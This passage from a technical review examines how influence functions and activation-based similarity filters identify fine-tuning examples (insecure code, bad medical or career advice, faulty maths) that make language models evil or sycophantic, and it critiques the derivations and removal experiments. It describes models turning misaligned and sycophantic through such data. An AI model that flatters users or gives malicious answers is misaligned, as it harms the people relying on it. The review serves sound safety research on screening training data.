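The second equation leaves out the parameters above the chosen layer. That does no harm if the curvature treats layers separately, as EK-FAC does, because ∇f is zero for those parameters. The score becomes

I(z) = −vᵀ J_q H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g

The algebra so far is exact, given the paper's simplification that each text has one activation instead of one per token. The next steps make four substitutions.

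**The Hessian becomes the identity.** This leaves

I(z) ≈ −vᵀ M g, where M = J_q J_zᵀ

Replacing the Hessian with the identity ignores the effect of the rest of the training data, which can reverse a ranking, as the two-parameter example showed. *Under the Influence* (2026) treats the identity as the simplest of three choices for the Hessian, and Kowal and colleagues themselves describe its record as mixed.

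Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much the Hessian matters in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They ranked 100,000 documents by influence for each of 100 queries to OLMo 2 1B, and compared the rankings with those of BM25, a standard keyword-matching score that doesn't use the model. On average, the influence ranking shared 11 of its top 100 documents with BM25 when it was computed with EK-FAC, and one when it was computed without the Hessian. Removing the Hessian must therefore change at least ten of the top 100 documents on average, and possibly far more.

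The substitution is justified for a different quantity, the effect of a single training step. TracIn uses the score without the Hessian for this purpose. For a small enough step of plain gradient descent, the score correctly gives the change in the trait's activation, so it is fair to call it a first-order approximation of that step's effect. The score is a heuristic for estimating what would happen if a developer removed the example and retrained.

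**The matrix M becomes the identity.** If a training step on a text z pushes the activation on z in some direction, M determines how the activation on another text q changes. Replacing M with the identity assumes that the push carries over to q in the same direction and with the same strength for every training example.

A single layer shows what goes missing. Suppose training changes only one weight matrix W, which turns an incoming activation h into the activation a = Wh. Then M works out exactly as

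M = (h_q · h_z) × identity

where h_q and h_z are the incoming activations for the query and the training example. The full score is therefore −(h_q · h_z)(v · g), and the substitution drops the first factor. Two training examples may have the same v · g while their values of h_q · h_z are 10 and 0.1. One then has a hundred times the influence of the other, but after the substitution they tie. If the factor is negative, training on the example even moves the query the opposite way.

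When every example in a dataset has about the same factor, dropping that factor doesn't change the ranking, but it may change it when the dataset mixes subjects. In a real model, with many layers, M can also turn one direction into another, so a push along the trait vector on an arithmetic problem might become a push in a different direction on a question about revenge. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) simplifies the dot product of two tokens' gradients by multiplying the similarity of the model's prediction errors by the dot product of the hidden activations, which keeps the kind of factor that a similarity filter drops.

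Kowal and colleagues make this substitution for efficiency and don't argue that M is close to the identity. The substitution probably introduces the most error of the four, because an influence estimate is largely meant to measure how far the effect of one text carries over to another.

**An activation difference replaces the loss gradient.** After the first two substitutions the score is −v · g. Kowal and colleagues reason that a large gradient goes with a large gap between the activation of the model's own answer and that of the training answer, and so they put the gap in its place:

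−g → a(x, y) − a(x, y′)

The gap between the two activations would equal the gradient if the loss were half the squared distance between them. But a language model's loss is the negative log-probability of the training tokens, and its gradient is computed by running the model on the training answer, without using any answer the model generates. The gap and the gradient do agree when the model is certain to give the training answer, because both are then zero. In other cases the link is an intuition, and ranking examples by the gap matches ranking them by the gradient only if the ratio between the two is roughly the same for every example.

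Dropping the model's own answer leaves v · a(x, y), the vector filter. Examples A and B showed what this step discards. It preserves the order of the training examples only if the model's own answers have about the same projection onto v for every prompt. Kowal and colleagues present the step as a way to save computation.

The paper's formula for Concept Influence lacks the minus sign, so it gives example B a score with the wrong sign. The loss on B should fall as the activation moves from the model's own (−0.5, 1) towards the training answer's (1.5, 2), so g points roughly along (−2, −1). The paper's simplified score, v · g, is then −2, which would wrongly mark B as an example that suppresses the trait. In the next line, the paper replaces g with the training activation minus the model's own, or (2, 1), which is the wrong direction for a loss gradient. This second error cancels the first,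 so projection difference has the correct sign. But a developer who programmed Concept Influence from the printed formula and deleted the highest-scoring examples would delete those that weaken the trait. Deleting the highest-scoring examples did reduce the trait in the paper's experiments, so the error is probably only in the text.

The derivation also leaves out a change of model. Its gradients come from the fine-tuned model, while Kowal and colleagues run the similarity filters on the model before fine-tuning. This lets a developer screen data before training on it. It also means that the filters measure a gap that fine-tuning has not yet closed, whereas the influence formula starts from a model that has already learned from the data.

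This reasoning therefore motivates the filters but does not show that their scores are close to those of Concept Influence. A first-order approximation normally keeps the linear part of a function, and its error vanishes as some quantity becomes small. Here, no such quantity exists after the first substitution. M does not approach the identity as the learning rate falls or the dataset grows, and the paper does not bound the error at any step.

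### How far the scores agree

The approximation has no proof, but Kowal and colleagues partly tested its accuracy by calculating the correlations between the scores from influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. They did this on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. The three methods that use the trait vector almost always agreed with one another more than the two similarity filters agreed with influence functions. The correlation between influence functions and Concept Influence was between 0.37 and 0.45 on every dataset except the medical one.

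The reduction starts from Concept Influence, so similarity filters should resemble Concept Influence more than they resemble a classical influence function. The results fit that prediction, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the methods agree because they use the same direction. If some training answers are openly malicious, any score built on a malice vector is likely to rank them highly, whether or not it measures the effects of training. Comparing the finished methods cannot distinguish between these explanations. Recalculating the score after each substitution would show where the methods stop agreeing, and repeating the comparison with a vector unrelated to the harmful content would show whether the agreement depends on that content being obvious.

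The two gradient methods use the same model, Hessian approximation and training gradients, and differ only in the query. Yet their scores have a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, so a straight-line fit to one set accounts for only 14 to 20 per cent of the variance in the other. Neither method is necessarily wrong, because the classical influence function predicts the probability of certain answers, while Concept Influence predicts an activation. But even a filter that approximated Concept Influence perfectly would approximate the classical influence function poorly, so "influence" in the claim has to mean influence on the trait vector.

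Kowal and colleagues come close to conceding that similarity filters do not approximate influence functions. They conclude that the correlations indicate "fundamentally different notions of influence", and that the filters do not account for what would happen if an example were removed or reweighted. An influence function is meant to predict the result of reweighting, so it is hard to justify calling the filters approximations of one.

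Schoenegger and Roth (2026) made a broader comparison in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They applied 12 methods to seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Methods that used the same source of information tended to resemble one another, but here too agreement was weak between gradient methods and methods based on the model's activations. This pattern held across models and datasets. None of the 12 methods uses a trait vector. The activation methods compare a training text with a single query text, so they are related to similarity filters but are not similarity filters themselves.

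Schoenegger and Roth argue that rank correlation can understate agreement, because a developer may only need to know which of two examples matters more. So for each query, they fitted a small regression that used the difference between two documents' scores under one method to predict their order under another. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods of the same kind. It was high between gradient similarity and a Hessian-based influence function, even though the average rank correlation between the two was negligible.

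The two findings are related. If two methods order a random pair of documents the same way with probability p, their Kendall rank correlation is 2p − 1. A regression with one input can only keep the order or reverse it, so an accuracy of 0.75 implies a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5 for that query. An average near zero would then suggest that the order is preserved for some queries and reversed for others. The regression is fitted to the slower method's rankings, so it can learn which queries are reversed, but a developer who uses only the faster method doesn't have those rankings. When the order is reversed, deleting the top of the faster method's ranking removes the wrong examples.

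A fast method can draw up a useful shortlist for a slower one only if it keeps most of the documents the slower one would rank highest. Anders and colleagues recommend shortlisting by keyword matching, then running an influence function on the documents that remain. Schoenegger and Roth advise developers to choose a shortlisting method of the same kind as the final one, and the figures from Anders and colleagues support this advice. Only 28 of the influence function's top 100 documents were among the top 1,000 for keyword matching, so a shortlist of 1,000 from the full 100,000 would have lost the other 72. Anders and colleagues expect comparisons of embeddings to do better than keywords. A shortlist from a trait vector might do better still if the final ranking uses Concept Influence with the same vector. The correlations give less reason to expect this when the final ranking comes from a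 classical influence function.

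## Experiments that mix harmful examples with harmless ones

Retraining is the only way to test whether a method is right, because correlations only measure whether two methods agree. Several groups have run removal tests on datasets that are half harmful and half harmless. Because the examples are labeled, a filter's mistakes are easy to count, and a perfect filter could delete all the harmful data and still leave half the dataset to train on.

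### Four datasets, two traits and two models

Kowal and colleagues ran the widest of these tests. They used the two open models from Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B, and two of its traits, "evil" and sycophancy. The trait vectors came from layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. Each model trained on four datasets, one at a time:

- **Opinions.** The prompts are survey questions on politics and society. Asked whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, the harmless answer sets out both views. The harmful one cites invented leaked documents about a German plan for dominance.
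- **Medical advice.** Harmless answers give safe guidance and refer the user to a doctor, while harmful ones recommend things like skipping insulin.
- **Code.** The harmful programs have security holes. Some paste whatever a user types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own.
- **Maths.** These are the school problems with correct or faulty working.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA for one pass through the data. They ranked the examples by four methods: influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. For each ranking, they retrained models after deleting examples from the top or, in separate runs, from the bottom. Deleting the same number of examples from either end leaves datasets of equal size, so dataset size can't explain a difference between the two models' trait scores.

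All four methods found data that mattered in at least some settings. Deleting the highest-ranked examples generally lowered the trait score, and deleting the lowest-ranked ones generally raised it. But the best method changed with the trait, the dataset and the model:

| Model and trait | Opinions and medical advice | Insecure code | Faulty maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best, and both similarity filters beat influence functions | Concept Influence did best, but the full dataset gave a trait score of only about 1 | Concept Influence did best, and the vector filter sometimes failed |
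| Qwen, sycophancy | Projection difference did best | Projection difference and Concept Influence beat influence functions | Projection difference and Concept Influence beat influence functions |
| Llama, both traits | Influence functions trailed the methods that use a trait vector, and the vector filter did especially well on sycophancy | Training caused no misalignment | Influence functions trailed the methods that use a trait vector |

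The most consistent result is that Concept Influence beat classical influence functions. The two methods differ only in the query, so the improvement must come from using the trait vector as the target. This agrees with the earlier comparison of each method's highest-ranked topics.

Kowal and colleagues call projection difference less reliable on the maths data than the influence-based methods, but they also cite maths and the evil trait as a case where it performs strongly and the vector filter fails. Both remarks can be true if projection difference performed better than the vector filter but worse than the influence-based methods. Subtracting the model's own answer would then have recovered some of what the vector filter missed. This makes sense for arithmetic because two answers to the same problem share nearly everything except the faulty step, and the subtraction removes what they share.

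The insecure-code results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Kowal and colleagues describe substantial reductions in every setting, but a score of about 1 out of 100 can fall by only about one point, and in Llama there was nothing to reduce. Changes this small can hardly be used to rank the four methods.

Training on selected code had a much larger effect. According to the summary by Kowal and colleagues, a Qwen model had an evil score of about 1 after training on the full mixture and about 10 after training on a small subset chosen by influence. Across the datasets, training on the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model considerably more evil than training on everything. Kowal and colleagues take this to mean that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment.

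Much of the tenfold increase could come from leaving out the secure code, regardless of which insecure examples were kept. Secure code makes up half of the full mixture but very little of a subset drawn from the top of a good ranking. Comparing the subset with an equally large random sample of insecure code would show how much the choice of insecure examples matters. Without that comparison, the result shows that the ranking can separate harmful code from harmless code, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking finds the most harmful code.

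### Possible reasons for the variation

Kowal and colleagues suggest that projection difference did so well on sycophancy because Qwen's answers already scored about 5 out of 100 for sycophancy before fine-tuning. Projection difference subtracts the model's own answer, so it would favour examples that are more sycophantic than that answer, while the vector filter would also pick out examples that are only equally sycophantic.

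They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it. The figure of 5 alone doesn't explain why projection difference led on opinions and medical advice but not on code and maths, since the starting model was the same. The explanation works better if the model's flattery depends on the prompt. A question about the user's health or politics gives the model a chance to agree with them, but a request to write a function doesn't. Subtraction would then change the ranking a lot on opinions and medical advice and very little on code and maths. Anyone who has run projection difference can check this, because the method already computes how far the model's own answers project onto the trait vector.

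Kowal and colleagues report the pattern in Llama without explaining it. The classical query may work less well when a model is only mildly misaligned. They build the query from the fine-tuned model's worst-rated answers, and Llama became less misaligned than Qwen in some settings. If even the worst answers are fairly ordinary, their gradients will mostly reflect ordinary features. Concept Influence uses the same answers but targets the trait vector, and the similarity filters don't use the answers at all. This would explain the order of the methods in Llama, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to give Llama's influence function a set of clearly malicious answers written by another model.

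The variation also limits how far the result of a single removal test generalizes. Testing only evil in Qwen would have favored Concept Influence, while testing only sycophancy in Qwen, with opinions as the training data, would have favored projection difference.

### Removing clusters of related examples

Kowal and colleagues also tried deleting groups of examples that share a subject. They formed the groups using a sparse autoencoder built for a different model, from Google's Gemma family. Each group contained the training examples on which one of the autoencoder's features was active, so an example could belong to several groups. They ranked the groups by total influence and deleted whole groups from the top until they had removed at least a chosen share of the data.

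This test covered one combination, Qwen trained on the opinions dataset, with evil as the trait. Deleting groups from the top of the ranking lowered the trait more when the groups were ranked by Concept Influence than by classical influence functions. Deleting groups from the bottom also raised the trait more with Concept Influence. The differences were largest when between 25 and 80 per cent of the data had been deleted.

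Kowal and colleagues looked for the cause by examining which examples each ranking deleted. Under Concept Influence, the top fifth of the groups covered 70 per cent of the training examples, compared with about 50 per cent under classical influence functions. Concept Influence also deleted a higher proportion of harmful examples once more than half the data had been deleted. They suggest that Concept Influence is better at finding misaligned data because it concentrates influence in fewer groups with related meanings.

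The precision figures support only part of that account. The gap in trait scores opens when about 25 per cent of the data has been deleted, but the clear advantage in precision starts at about 50 per cent, so something else must explain the gap between those points. Perhaps Concept Influence was deleting more potent harmful examples, rather than a greater number of them. Results beyond 50 per cent also matter less in practice. Only half the dataset is harmful, so a perfect filter would have removed all the harmful data by then, and every later deletion would remove harmless data. At 80 per cent, even a perfect filter would have a precision of only 62.5 per cent.

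The coverage figures show that the groups are coarse. A developer who deleted the top fifth of groups ranked by Concept Influence would lose 70 per cent of the dataset, including harmless answers that make up at least 20 per cent of it. Groups do help people understand a ranking, because a label such as "conspiracy theories" is easier to review than thousands of separate scores. But the experiment compares two ways of ranking groups, so it doesn't establish that deleting groups works better than deleting individual examples.

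### Risky financial advice among ordinary conversations

None of Kowal and colleagues' four methods filters by text, but Rosser and Lee included a text-based filter in a test on OLMo 3 7B, a later model in the Allen Institute's OLMo series. They used the 12,000-example mixture described earlier, half risky financial advice and half ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat dataset. Each filter deleted 6,000 examples. To measure misalignment, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions and used GPT-4o to judge them.

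Besides an influence function that used EK-FAC, they tested three filters:

- **Activation shift** compares the model before and after fine-tuning. It takes the average change in activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and scores each training example by how far its own activations moved in that direction.
- **The probe** is a vector filter whose vector comes from a linear probe. A larger model, OLMo 3 32B, wrote the contrasting answers for training it.
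- **The language-model judge** was Google's Gemini Flash 3, which read every example and gave it a score from −5 to 5.

The results were:

| Filter | Harmful examples deleted | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
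| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, although it deleted 1,230 more harmful examples. With about 800 answers per model, that gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the answers are treated as independent, so the test is weak evidence that EK-FAC helped at all.

Activation shift deleted 191 fewer harmful examples than EK-FAC but led to about half as many misaligned answers. The difference in misaligned answers is about four times its standard error, so the sampling of answers is unlikely to explain it. Differences between training runs could still explain some of it, because Rosser and Lee report only one rate for each filter.

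If every harmful example contributed equally, the misalignment rate would depend only on how many remained. A straight line between the results for random removal and the probe gives a rough estimate of that rate. It predicts 6.4 per cent for activation shift, close to the 6.14 per cent that Rosser and Lee measured. For EK-FAC it predicts 5.1 per cent, but the measured rate was more than twice that. EK-FAC therefore did much worse than the number of harmful examples it left in the data would suggest.

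The gradient-based filter may have left in the data the financial advice that did the most to teach the model the trait, because examples that the trained model has learned well have small gradients and could therefore receive low scores. Odd or badly learned examples could score highest instead. Activation shift doesn't have this weakness, because it measures how much the model changed during training rather than how much it still has to learn.

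EK-FAC may also have removed harmless conversations that were restraining the trait. It removed 1,751 harmless conversations in total, and activation shift removed 1,942, so the number alone can't explain EK-FAC's result. But the two filters may have removed different kinds of conversation.

Rosser and Lee did not separate these possibilities. A developer could do so by training one model on the harmful examples that EK-FAC missed and another on those that activation shift missed, with the same harmless conversations in both. If the first model were still much more misaligned across several runs, the cause would be that the examples EK-FAC missed are more potent.

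The language-model judge did best because risky financial advice looks different from ordinary conversation. By reading the examples, it found 97.3 per cent of the harmful ones. The model trained on the remaining data gave no misaligned answers, even though 163 harmful examples were still there. Deleting examples by their true labels gave the same result. Xiao and Aranguri contrast such deliberately poisoned datasets with the fault they studied in OLMo 2, which arose during ordinary preference training. Rosser and Lee built the financial test to check that their filters worked. When they applied the same filters to ordinary assistant behaviours, most of the results were no better than removing examples at random.

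### Good and bad advice in equal parts

EK-FAC did much better in Paulo and colleagues' test on equal amounts of good and bad advice. They compared it with WildGuard, a text-based classifier that separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly.

The paper's main text is unclear about which filter worked better. It describes WildGuard as able to change the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC can, but then concludes that EK-FAC filters the data better. The appendix shows that EK-FAC worked better by a small margin.

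EK-FAC could work better than WildGuard despite being less accurate, partly because the two filters removed similar amounts of bad advice. Half of the data is bad advice, so a filter that deletes a fifth of the data can remove at most 40 per cent of the bad advice. WildGuard reached that maximum because all of its deletions were bad advice. About 96 per cent of EK-FAC's deletions were bad advice, so it removed about 38 per cent. Both filters left roughly three-fifths of the bad advice in place, and the result depended mostly on which examples remained.

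If the experiment had deleted half of the data, WildGuard could have removed nearly all the bad advice, as the language-model judge did with the financial data, and the order within the bad half would no longer have mattered. EK-FAC would have had to use the middle of its ranking, where it makes more mistakes. A text-based filter therefore helps most when a developer can delete everything it flags, and an influence estimate is more useful when the developer can delete only part of that data.

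Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only the top or bottom fifth of each ranking. A random fifth of the mixture misaligned a model, and the top fifth by either method caused more misalignment. The bottom fifth by either method caused none, even though about 4 per cent of the examples in EK-FAC's bottom fifth were bad advice. By contrast, when a dataset contains only bad advice, even the lowest-ranked examples misalign a model.

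Surprisingly, EK-FAC did very well here but very badly on the financial data. Both datasets were half harmful, and the good and bad advice should, if anything, have been harder to tell apart, because both halves were advice, whereas the financial examples could be distinguished from general conversation by subject alone. The studies differ in several ways that might explain the different results.

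One difference between the studies is the query. Paulo and colleagues weight good and bad answers in opposite directions, which cancels features that the two share. Another is how much data each study deleted, since a method that is accurate at the top of its ranking can look poor once a developer deletes half the data. The starting model may matter too. Paulo and colleagues mainly use a version of OLMo 3 7B that has already learned to act as an assistant, while Rosser and Lee's main experiments start from an earlier version that mostly hasn't. If their financial test did the same, the model would have been learning from the ordinary conversations how to answer questions at all. That could have made any answer more likely, including a misaligned one, so EK-FAC's high scores for those conversations would have been correct. Deleting them would then do little to remove the malice.

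### Insecure code and harmful answers in gradient space

Advice about money or careers clearly resembles the questions that researchers use to measure misalignment, but insecure code bears very little resemblance to them. Insecure code is therefore a harder case for any method that looks for a link between training data and harmful answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reveal that link.

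Their method, SimpleLoRIF, is a form of gradient similarity, because it leaves out the curvature. It computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in the model and compresses them in two steps. First, a random projection shrinks the gradient of each weight matrix to a table with 32 rows and 32 columns. The program then approximates that table by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, so that it has to store 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of a training example z and a query q is

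s(z, q) = Σ (u_z · u_q)(v_z · v_q)

where the sum runs over the weight matrices. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients, but the program never has to rebuild them.

Reddy and colleagues applied it to two models that others had misaligned by training them on insecure code: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the answers that a Claude model judged clearly misaligned. They then scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average similarity to those answers.

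The AUC for telling insecure programs from secure ones was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. Reddy and colleagues repeated the measurement with each model as it was before the insecure-code training, and also with harmful answers taken from the other model:

| Model that computes the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after insecure-code training |
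|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The insecure code and the harmful answers align in gradient space, but how strongly depends on the model. In Qwen the alignment is weak, and it disappears or reverses when the answers come from Mistral. At an AUC of 0.247, secure code scores higher than insecure code about three times out of four, so a developer who deleted the top-ranked programs would mostly delete secure ones. Mistral's gradients worked nearly as well with Qwen's answers as with its own, so the problem lies in Qwen's gradients, not simply in using another model's answers.

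Before the insecure-code training, every AUC was fairly close to 0.5. Reddy and colleagues also tested smaller Qwen coding models that had not had this training. The AUC rose from 0.507 at half a billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. Gradients taken before the training would therefore have been little help in screening this dataset. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link emerges only once the model has become misaligned.

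Both models had trained on the insecure programs but not on the secure ones, which complicates the interpretation of the AUC. Training a model on secure code after it has learned to write insecure code moves its parameters back towards their earlier values. This should also make the harmful answers less likely, because it undoes the training that produced them. The AUC could therefore be above 0.5 because the secure programs would reverse the training, even if the individual insecure programs don't resemble the harmful answers in any further way.

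This would still be a real connection between writing insecure code and giving harmful answers. But a filter has to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones after the model has trained on both, which is a different situation. Reddy and colleagues could check by training a model on both halves, or by scoring insecure programs that the model had never seen. They did not run a removal test on the insecure code, and the AUCs alone don't show whether deleting the highest-ranked programs would reduce misalignment more than deleting others.

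### Whether gradient methods cope better with a change of subject

Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are more robust when the training data and the test questions are about different things, and that similarity filters work well when the two are close. They argue that this is because only gradient methods model the effect of reweighting an example. If the pattern held generally, developers would have a simple rule for choosing a method.

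This explanation is plausible for the faulty maths. A similarity filter measures signs of malice in the activations of a training answer, and a faulty sum shows little if any. Training on the sum may still change how the model answers a question about revenge, and in principle a gradient can be used to detect that effect.

The rule rests mainly on results for the evil trait in Qwen, where the vector filter sometimes failed on maths. Other results fit it less well. For sycophancy in the same model, projection difference beat classical influence functions on the same maths data and on insecure code, although it ignores gradients and should, according to the rule, do worse on those datasets. For both traits in Llama, classical influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait vector, and Kowal and colleagues mention no exception for maths.

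Concept Influence has a better record than the rule as a whole. It outperformed classical influence functions throughout, and it was the best of the four methods for the evil trait in Qwen on every dataset. But it uses a trait vector as well as gradients, so its success can't be credited to gradients alone. Classical influence functions also use gradients, yet they didn't share its advantage for sycophancy on code and maths.

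The methods also examine different models, since only the similarity filters use the model before fine-tuning. A model that has turned malicious after training on faulty sums may represent those sums differently from one that hasn't. The advantage on maths might come from using the fine-tuned model, and a similarity filter applied to that model might share it. Kowal and colleagues list a systematic comparison of the two models, across all the methods, as future work.

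The results from Reddy and colleagues make this a serious possibility. Their method used gradients both before and after fine-tuning, but it separated insecure from secure code well only after fine-tuning, and only in one of the two models. Gradients alone were not enough to handle the change of subject. The improvement may be partly because the model was not trained on the secure code, an advantage that would disappear with a mixed dataset. Rosser and Lee's test provides similar evidence, since the activation shift uses the fine-tuned model without gradients and did better than EK-FAC. However, financial advice is closer to the test questions than code or arithmetic is, so that result doesn't show how well the method would handle a larger change of subject.

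Two experiments would help settle the question. One would run all four of Kowal and colleagues' methods on the fine-tuned model, and the similarity filters on both models, to see whether the advantage on maths comes from using gradients or from the choice of model. The other would keep the harmful trait fixed and vary in steps how much the training data differs in subject from the test questions, because "different subject" currently means little more than maths or code instead of advice or opinions. Until someone runs these experiments, a developer with data like the faulty sums has some reason to prefer Concept Influence to the vector filter, but little reason to expect a classical influence function to beat projection difference.

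## Experiments in which every training example is harmful

When every training example is harmful, a filter gains nothing from telling harmful examples from harmless ones, though that can be enough to do well on a half-harmful dataset. Even random removal has a precision of 100 per cent, so a method can beat it only by finding the examples that contribute most to the trait. There are no labels for how strongly each example affects a model, so retraining is the only way to check a method's ranking of the examples.

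No developer would knowingly train an assistant on a dataset in which every example is harmful, but developers face the same problem of choosing which examples to delete whenever they can delete only some of the suspicious data.

### Removing the most influential bad advice

Paulo and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, ran the main experiment of this kind. They used three datasets, on cars, careers and education, each with about 5,900 questions paired with wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, their judge rated more than 95 per cent of OLMo 3 7B's answers as aligned. After fine-tuning on any of the three datasets, the model gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time. With the career data, the rate of misaligned answers was generally highest on questions about safety, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil, but the model also gave misaligned answers to questions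 about politics or boredom.

They ranked the examples by EK-FAC, by gradient similarity and by WildGuard's harmfulness score, then deleted a share from the top or the bottom and retrained twelve models for each condition. Deleting a fifth of the career advice by influence gave these results:

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | Almost unchanged |
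| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The five-point drop is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Each condition has 5,280 answers, 440 from each of twelve models, so the drop is about five times its standard error if the answers are treated as independent.

The rise from deleting the least influential fifth is twice as large. It is also more surprising, because those examples are bad advice too. They apparently teach the trait so weakly that they dilute the rest of the dataset, much as harmless examples would. If each example made a fixed contribution and the misalignment rate were the average of those contributions, the rates in the table would imply an average contribution of about 65 per cent from the most influential fifth and 5 to 10 per cent from the least influential. A model trained on the least influential fifth alone would then be little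 worse than the original.

Even the lowest-ranked bad advice misaligns a model when it is the only training data, so the examples' contributions do not simply average out. Adding up influence scores is therefore a poor way to predict how much removing examples will reduce misalignment, but the scores can still be useful for ranking the examples.

Training on selected examples shows how redundant the data is. Paulo and colleagues trained models on only the most influential 1 to 5 per cent of each dataset, repeating the examples to keep the number of training steps about the same. The top 5 per cent is roughly 295 examples, each seen about twenty times. These small sets recovered a large part of the misalignment that the full dataset caused, while sets of the same size from the bottom of the ranking caused much less. If a few hundred examples can cause this much misalignment, the four-fifths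 of the data left after a deletion still contain plenty to teach the trait. Even if the ranking is good, a model that gives misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time is unusable.

The models trained on separate tenths of the ranking, about 590 examples each, were also more misaligned when the examples had higher influence scores. WildGuard's ranking was also somewhat informative, but deleting its top examples rather than its bottom ones generally made less difference than with the gradient methods. Ranking by training loss had little or no effect, which rules out the explanation that influence scores merely identify the examples the model predicts least accurately.

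EK-FAC and gradient similarity gave similar results, so the curvature correction added little here. Leaving out the Hessian changed the ranking considerably when Anders and colleagues ranked a varied set of documents. Wrong advice on one subject is far more uniform, so the correction may affect all the examples in much the same way. Also, when a test deletes a fifth of the data, changes in order within that fifth don't affect the result. For a developer with a dataset like this one, gradient similarity is the sensible first choice because it avoids the computation needed to estimate the curvature.

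A large gap in the experiment is that it includes no filter based on activations. WildGuard was built to recognise harmful content in general, and a vector filter or projection difference with a misalignment vector might rank bad advice better. The results therefore support the claim that gradient methods outperform one text classifier, but not that they outperform similarity filters.

### Using one model's scores to filter another's data

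Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of compute, so a developer might prefer to score the data with a small stand-in model. That works only if the same examples are influential in both models.

Paulo and colleagues compared gradient-similarity scores across models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. When they fine-tuned the same model with different random seeds, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. On the car advice, most correlations between different models were 0.3 to 0.6. On the career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations.

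Random variation between training runs accounts for only part of this disagreement. If that variation alone limits the correlation to about 0.8, a correlation of 0.45 between two models corresponds to roughly 0.56 with the variation removed (0.45 ÷ 0.8). Which advice matters would still differ substantially between the models.

Paulo and colleagues confirmed the difference by retraining OLMo 3 7B on data filtered with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these scores separated more harmful from less harmful advice, but the gap between deleting the top fifth and deleting the bottom fifth was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they retrained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B.

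Choosing a stand-in from the same family did not reliably help. Some of the best scores for Llama and Qwen models came from models in other families. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model gave the 7-billion-parameter model only about half the gap that its own scores did. Good transfer from one model to another also did not guarantee good transfer in the reverse direction.

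A bad stand-in can be worse than none, because if its ranking is reversed, deleting the top fifth removes the mildest advice. On the career data, that would raise misalignment from about 45 to almost 55 per cent. A developer who uses a stand-in should therefore retrain the target model at least twice before trusting the scores, once without the top of the ranking and once without the bottom.

Small models appear to be better guides to larger ones in other kinds of training. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models from scratch on ten different data distributions and measured their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were poor guides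 on two of the six test sets.

These comparisons are easier in two ways. Switching from one data source to another is a much bigger change than swapping one piece of bad career advice for another. The small and large models also shared a design and were trained on the same data from the start, whereas OLMo, Qwen and Llama were pretrained on different data.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested scores for individual examples in image classifiers, measuring how well the scores predicted the large model's losses after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the correlation was 0.21 with the large model's own scores and 0.19 with scores from models 1,000 times smaller. The small models' scores were therefore almost as good as the large model's, but both were weak predictors.

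Reddy and colleagues scored a general instruction dataset with a Qwen model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the filtered data made larger models from three families harder to jailbreak. Their test on insecure code was less successful, and one model's ranking reversed when the harmful answers came from another model. They suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful answers is less direct than a general weakening of safety, and therefore more specific to each model.

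Indirectness cannot fully explain the imperfect transfer, because bad advice is fairly close to the test questions and its scores also transferred imperfectly. The task may matter too. Scores from different models could agree on which examples in a varied dataset resemble unsafe answers but differ in how they rank thousands of examples that all resemble them. If so, a small stand-in model is a more reasonable choice for screening a general dataset than for ranking data already known to be harmful.

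### Why some bad advice does more harm

To look for properties that would explain the rankings, Paulo and colleagues asked a language model to rate each example for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate. Selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. The researchers concluded that they had no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

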